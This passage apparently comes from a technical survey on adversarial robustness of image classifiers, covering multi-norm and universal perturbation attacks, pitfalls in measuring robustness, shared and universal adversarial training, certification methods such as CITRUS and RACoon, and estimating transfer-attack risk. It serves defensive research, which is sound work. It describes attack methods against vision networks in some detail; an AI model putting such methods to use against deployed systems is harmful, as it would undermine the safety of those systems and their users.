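Maini and colleagues choose the norm at each step of the attack. From the current perturbation, they take one step suited to each norm, project each result onto that norm's budget and keep the one with the highest loss. Separate attacks would each miss the directions available under the other norms. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the combined attack reached 47.0% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3, 2.0 and 10, their network reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier result.

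These attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. The same definition would apply to a universal perturbation, but the percentages wouldn't, since a universal attacker is weaker. Even robustness to the union of the three limits doesn't cover every mixture of allowed perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the union allows changing all values by 0.03 or changing one value by 1. The midpoint of these two perturbations has an ℓ∞ norm of at least 0.48, an ℓ2 norm of about 1 and an ℓ1 norm above 45, so it exceeds all three limits.

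### Faults that spoil a measurement

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an undefended LeNet on MNIST with the 2016 algorithm and with gradient steps. Both attacks used the same 5,000 images, ten passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 76.5 out of 255. The network's accuracy was 24.9% under the 2016 algorithm and 5.7% under gradient steps. Someone with only the first result would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 19 percentage points.

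Using too few images has the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a low fooling rate on GoogLeNet with only 500 sample images, but that rate is due more to the attacker's lack of data than to the network.

Testing on the images used to compute the perturbation biases the result in the opposite direction, making the network look weaker than it is. With 5,000 images, the difference is modest. Inception-V1 was 17.2% accurate on those images and 19.8% accurate on new ones. The real gap is a little wider because the network was more accurate on the sample images before the perturbation. It kept 22% of its original accuracy on them and 28% on new images. For small samples, such as groups of ten, results on the sample give almost no information about results on new images.

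Counting images that the network already gets wrong also exaggerates the attack. An undefended AlexNet labels 56.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a perturbation with no effect at all would have a "success rate" of 43.6% if one simply subtracted accuracy from 1. If accuracy falls from a to a′, the attack has spoiled at least

$$\frac{a-a'}{a}$$

of the correct answers, and somewhat more if it also corrected some mistakes. For AlexNet under the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, accuracy fell to 3.9%, so the attack success rate was at least 93%. Mummadi and colleagues' smallest budget has a similar problem, because it counts all errors. An ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 77.6% needs 52.6 more points of error to reach 75%, while a hardened network with a clean accuracy of 72.7% needs only 47.7. The measure therefore slightly understates how much the training helped.

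A test can also fail if its attacker knows nothing about the defence. Mummadi and colleagues make this objection to defences that put an extra network in front of the classifier to detect or remove universal perturbations. An attacker who knows about the extra network can compute the perturbation through both networks together, which is how similar earlier defences against single-image attacks failed.

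### Training against a shared perturbation

Adversarial training for single images also protects against universal perturbations, but it asks for more than is necessary. Mummadi and colleagues compare three averages of the loss L over the data: without a perturbation, with the worst shared perturbation, and with the worst perturbation for each image separately. For any set S of allowed perturbations that includes zero,

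$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\xi\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\xi\in S}L(x+\xi)\Big]$$

Suppose one perturbation raises only image A's loss from 0 to 1, and another does the same only to image B's. The average loss over the two images is 0 with no perturbation, 0.5 when either perturbation is applied to both, and 1 when each image gets the perturbation that affects it. A network trained to reduce the last average uses part of its capacity to guard against a harm that a universal attacker, who must apply the same perturbation to every image, can't cause.

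Computing a strong universal perturbation at every training step would take too long, because it needs thousands of images. Shared adversarial training uses small groups instead:

1. Group: split each batch of 128 images into groups of s.
2. Attack: compute one perturbation per group by projected gradient descent on the average loss, with each image's loss capped.
3. Train: update the network on a weighted mix of perturbed and normal images.

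With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. As s doubles, the average loss of the best group perturbations can only stay the same or fall, but never below that of the best universal perturbation. A group perturbation still tends to fit its own images too closely to be a good universal attack. The gradients take the same amount of computation for any s. An epoch, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training images, took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences that computed universal perturbations separately.

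The budgets in this table are on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Normal | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Shared, s = 64 | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Shared, s = 64 | About 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, WRN-50 | Normal | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, WRN-50 | Shared, s = 32 | No loss | 15.0 |
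| ImageNet, 200 classes, WRN-50 | Shared, s = 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Losing three to five points of clean accuracy thus tripled the budget the attacker needed. Ordinary adversarial training also did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, where the smallest budget was only about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy. The ranking held when the attacker switched to the 2016 algorithm with a fixed budget of 20, so the benefit isn't limited to the attack used in training. The CIFAR-10 tests used 512 images, so an error rate near 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

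The two kinds of training differed more in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. To make the network misclassify 95% of the pixels with a universal perturbation, an attacker needed a budget of 8.5 on the undefended network, 25 after ordinary adversarial training and 47.8 after shared training. Ordinary training protected better against perturbations computed for a single image. To make the network output the segmentation of a chosen, unrelated scene, the attacker needed a budget of 11 after ordinary training but only 5.9 after shared training.

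Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker who knows the image can weaken its edges as well as add new shapes, while a universal perturbation can only add shapes because it is made without knowing the image. Shared training therefore mainly teaches the network to ignore added structure. Forcing the chosen scene with a universal perturbation took a budget of 111.7, almost half the full range, and the perturbation obscured the original picture. As with a patch that covers the whole object, success with such a large perturbation is little evidence of a weakness in the network.

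Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation throughout training. After each update of the network's parameters, they change the perturbation by one gradient-sign step of size ε and clip it to the budget. This roughly doubles the training time. A cheaper version takes both gradients from the same backward pass and costs almost nothing extra. With a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, the WideResNet's accuracies were:

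| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Single images, one-step attack | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Single images, projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training on single-image perturbations left a smaller gap between clean and attacked accuracy (1.2 points) than universal training did (1.7 points). Universal training still had higher attacked accuracy because it reduced clean accuracy less, and it took about a quarter of the computation.

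Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet. With a budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack, with a clean accuracy of 48.4%. Mummadi and colleagues had questioned whether a single perturbation, updated in small steps, can stay effective while the network is also changing. The gap between the two versions is consistent with that concern but doesn't test it directly. ResNet-101 did much better, with universal training raising its accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

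### Why proofs for single images understate robustness

All of these accuracies come from specific attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy. Only a certificate gives a lower bound. As with patches, certificates computed for each image separately also hold against universal perturbations, but they can greatly underestimate accuracy against them.

Suppose a perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Image A has margin 0.5 − δ and image B has margin 0.5 + δ, so the network misclassifies A when δ is above 0.5 and B when δ is below −0.5. Proofs that treat each image separately can't certify either one, because some allowed δ fools each. But no single δ fools both, so the network always classifies at least one correctly, and the certified accuracy against a shared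 perturbation is 50%.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, turned this observation into the first certificate for universal perturbations that works on any trained network. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for one image and a small network, so they begin with a simpler lower bound. For image i and wrong class j, they replace each nonlinear function in the network with straight lines above and below it and carry these through the layers. The result is a bound on the margin that is linear in the perturbation:

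$$m_{ij}(x_i+\delta)\;\ge\;a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\qquad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A proof for a single image would now insert the worst δ for that image, which lowers the bound to bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁. Zeng and colleagues keep δ as a variable that all images have in common and solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(\delta),\qquad q_i(\delta)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}>0\text{ for every wrong class }j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

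This is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One yes-or-no variable per image indicates whether the answer is still guaranteed to be correct, and others identify the closest wrong class. A standard solver finds the minimum. Five images and ten classes require 50 of these variables, whatever the size of the network. Encoding the whole network this way would require a number of variables proportional to the number of neurons.

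The network's accuracy on the batch is guaranteed to be at least this minimum. The δ that attains the minimum may not fool the real network, because the linear bounds may be loose. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on several convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report much tighter guarantees than single-image proofs give. The guarantees also cover backdoor triggers (patterns that an attacker has trained a network to respond to) within the norm limit, and they can be computed without knowledge of the training data.

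A universal perturbation has to work on images outside the batch as well, so Zeng and colleagues extend the guarantee to the whole population. With probability at least 1 − η over the random choice of n images, the accuracy under every allowed perturbation is at least the batch's certified accuracy minus t, where

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac4n\ln\frac1\eta$$

The worst perturbation for the whole population doesn't depend on which images one draws, so its certified accuracy on the batch is close to its certified accuracy on the population. The minimum over all perturbations on the batch can't be higher than this perturbation's certified accuracy on the batch.

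At 95% confidence, t is 72 percentage points for a batch of five images, 13 for 100, 4 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000. With only five images, almost nothing of the guarantee remains. Larger batches give better guarantees for the population but make the integer programme harder to solve.

A way around this is to certify many small groups and average the results. The average is still a valid lower limit for the full test set, because the attacker's single perturbation is among those allowed in every group. This limit is somewhat pessimistic because the calculation, like shared adversarial training, gives each group its own worst perturbation.

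Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, tighten the linear bounds themselves. A line that bounds a nonlinear function from below can have different slopes, and the slope that gives the best bound for one image may not give the best guarantee for the group. Their verifier, RACoon, uses gradient steps to adjust the slopes for all images together, including those in the hidden layers, before it solves the integer programme.

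### Training for a certificate

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, certified CIFAR-10 networks on groups of five images with a budget of 8/255. The guaranteed accuracy was 0.87% for universal adversarial training, 1.51% for a variant with a separate perturbation for each class, and 0% for single-image adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues had measured about 92% accuracy under attack for universal training. If the two papers tested comparable networks, the true worst-case accuracy may lie anywhere between 0.87% and 92%. Most of this gap is probably due to loose bounds rather than undiscovered attacks, but neither result can confirm that.

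Certified training makes the bounds tighter by including them in the loss. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces every pixel value with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes an interval for each neuron in turn. The network is certified on an image if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. Intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If one neuron outputs z and another −z, with z between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives the range −2 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and training against them greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

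SABR, an earlier method, reduces the errors by using much smaller intervals, centred on one adversarial perturbation of the image. Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, changes where these small boxes lie. In each batch, it does the following:

1. Attack: compute an adversarial perturbation vⱼ for every image j.
2. Exchange: add to each image i the perturbations of all the other images in the batch, but not its own.
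3. Bound: put a small box around each of these points, compute intervals through the network and add up the resulting losses.

Training leaves out an image's own perturbation because a perturbation that fools only one image is not a universal threat. Xu and Singh prove that, if the worst universal perturbation fools at least two images, the worst universal loss is at most the average, over all images, of the worst loss from any perturbation that fools at least two images. For each image, one can replace the perturbations that fool at least two images with those that fool some other image. The small boxes cover only part of this second set, so the guarantee comes from certifying the finished network rather than from the training.

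The table compares CITRUS with three methods that train for single-image certificates. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy against universal perturbations:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Intervals only | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.8% / 98.1% | 99.2% / 98.4% | 99.2% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7% / 94.8% | 98.8% / 95.4% | 98.5% / 95.2% | 99.0% / 95.6% |
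| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.8% / 59.4% | 79.2% / 65.4% | 79.8% / 66.6% | 83.5% / 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% / 39.1% | 52.4% / 41.6% | 52.8% / 40.9% | 63.1% / 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.9% / 18.5% | 28.9% / 21.5% | 29.0% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

CITRUS has the best certified accuracy in three of the five settings, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and is 1.7 points behind SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its main advantage is clean accuracy, which is up to 10.3 points higher. An additional experiment supports leaving each image's own perturbation out of the training. When Xu and Singh put it back, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%.

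Obtaining a certificate still means giving up much clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, universal adversarial training keeps a clean accuracy of about 94%, some 31 points higher than that of the network with the 39.9% guarantee. CITRUS's training time also grows with the square of the batch size, and Xu and Singh tried batches of at most ten images. They warn that networks trained this way may give a false sense of security if an attacker can compute a new perturbation for every image.

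These results also imply that if one network in a set has a certified accuracy of c, no universal perturbation can fool all the networks at once on more than a share 1 − c of the images. The limit is 33.0% for any set that contains the CITRUS network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however weak the other networks are. Zeng and colleagues' programme could give a tighter limit if it included linear bounds for every network, all in terms of the same δ, and counted an image as misclassified only when no network was certain to classify it correctly. The number of integer variables would grow in proportion to the number of networks.

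### Estimating the risk of transferred attacks

A defender usually doesn't know which surrogates an attacker will use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testing every possible surrogate and attack is infeasible, and propose testing a small, deliberately varied selection. They want organisations to be able to quantify this risk, partly because regulations such as the EU AI Act require them to show that their systems are robust.

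Their selection depends on centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a measure of how similarly two networks process the same images. For each network, one records how alike its internal activations are for every pair of images, which gives a table of similarities. After centring the tables, CKA is the cosine between them, so it runs from 0 to 1. The proposed test has four steps:

1. Compare: compute the CKA between the network under test and each candidate surrogate.
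2. Select: take at least one surrogate with a high CKA, for example 0.55 or more, and at least one with a low CKA, for example 0.35 or less. Cox and Bunzel ask for more than two surrogates in total and recommend five or more.
3. Attack: compute perturbations on the surrogates and measure how often they fool the network under test.
4. Estimate: fit a regression to the results to predict the risk from other surrogates.

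Surrogates similar to the target should reveal the attacks most likely to transfer. Dissimilar surrogates are meant to find weaknesses that the similar ones miss, because testing with several near-copies of one network mostly repeats the same test. This is consistent with the ensemble experiments, in which attacks built on four different designs transferred far better than attacks built on many variants of one.

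Cox and Bunzel report no experiments of their own and don't specify the regression, so the accuracy of the estimates is not yet known. The thresholds may also be hard to meet. Cox and Bunzel cite a range of 0.32 to 0.57 for most pairs of convolutional networks, with a median of about 0.45, which leaves few candidates above 0.55. Even if the thresholds were met, a regression on five surrogates would be imprecise.

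Similarity between models also doesn't fully predict transfer, since the sparse perturbation that Kuvshinova and colleagues made for Inception-v3 fooled ViT more often than the one they made for ViT. Transfer depends heavily on the attack too. A useful estimate would therefore need to test several attacks and budgets for each surrogate and report the highest success rate along with the average, since an attacker can choose the best combination.
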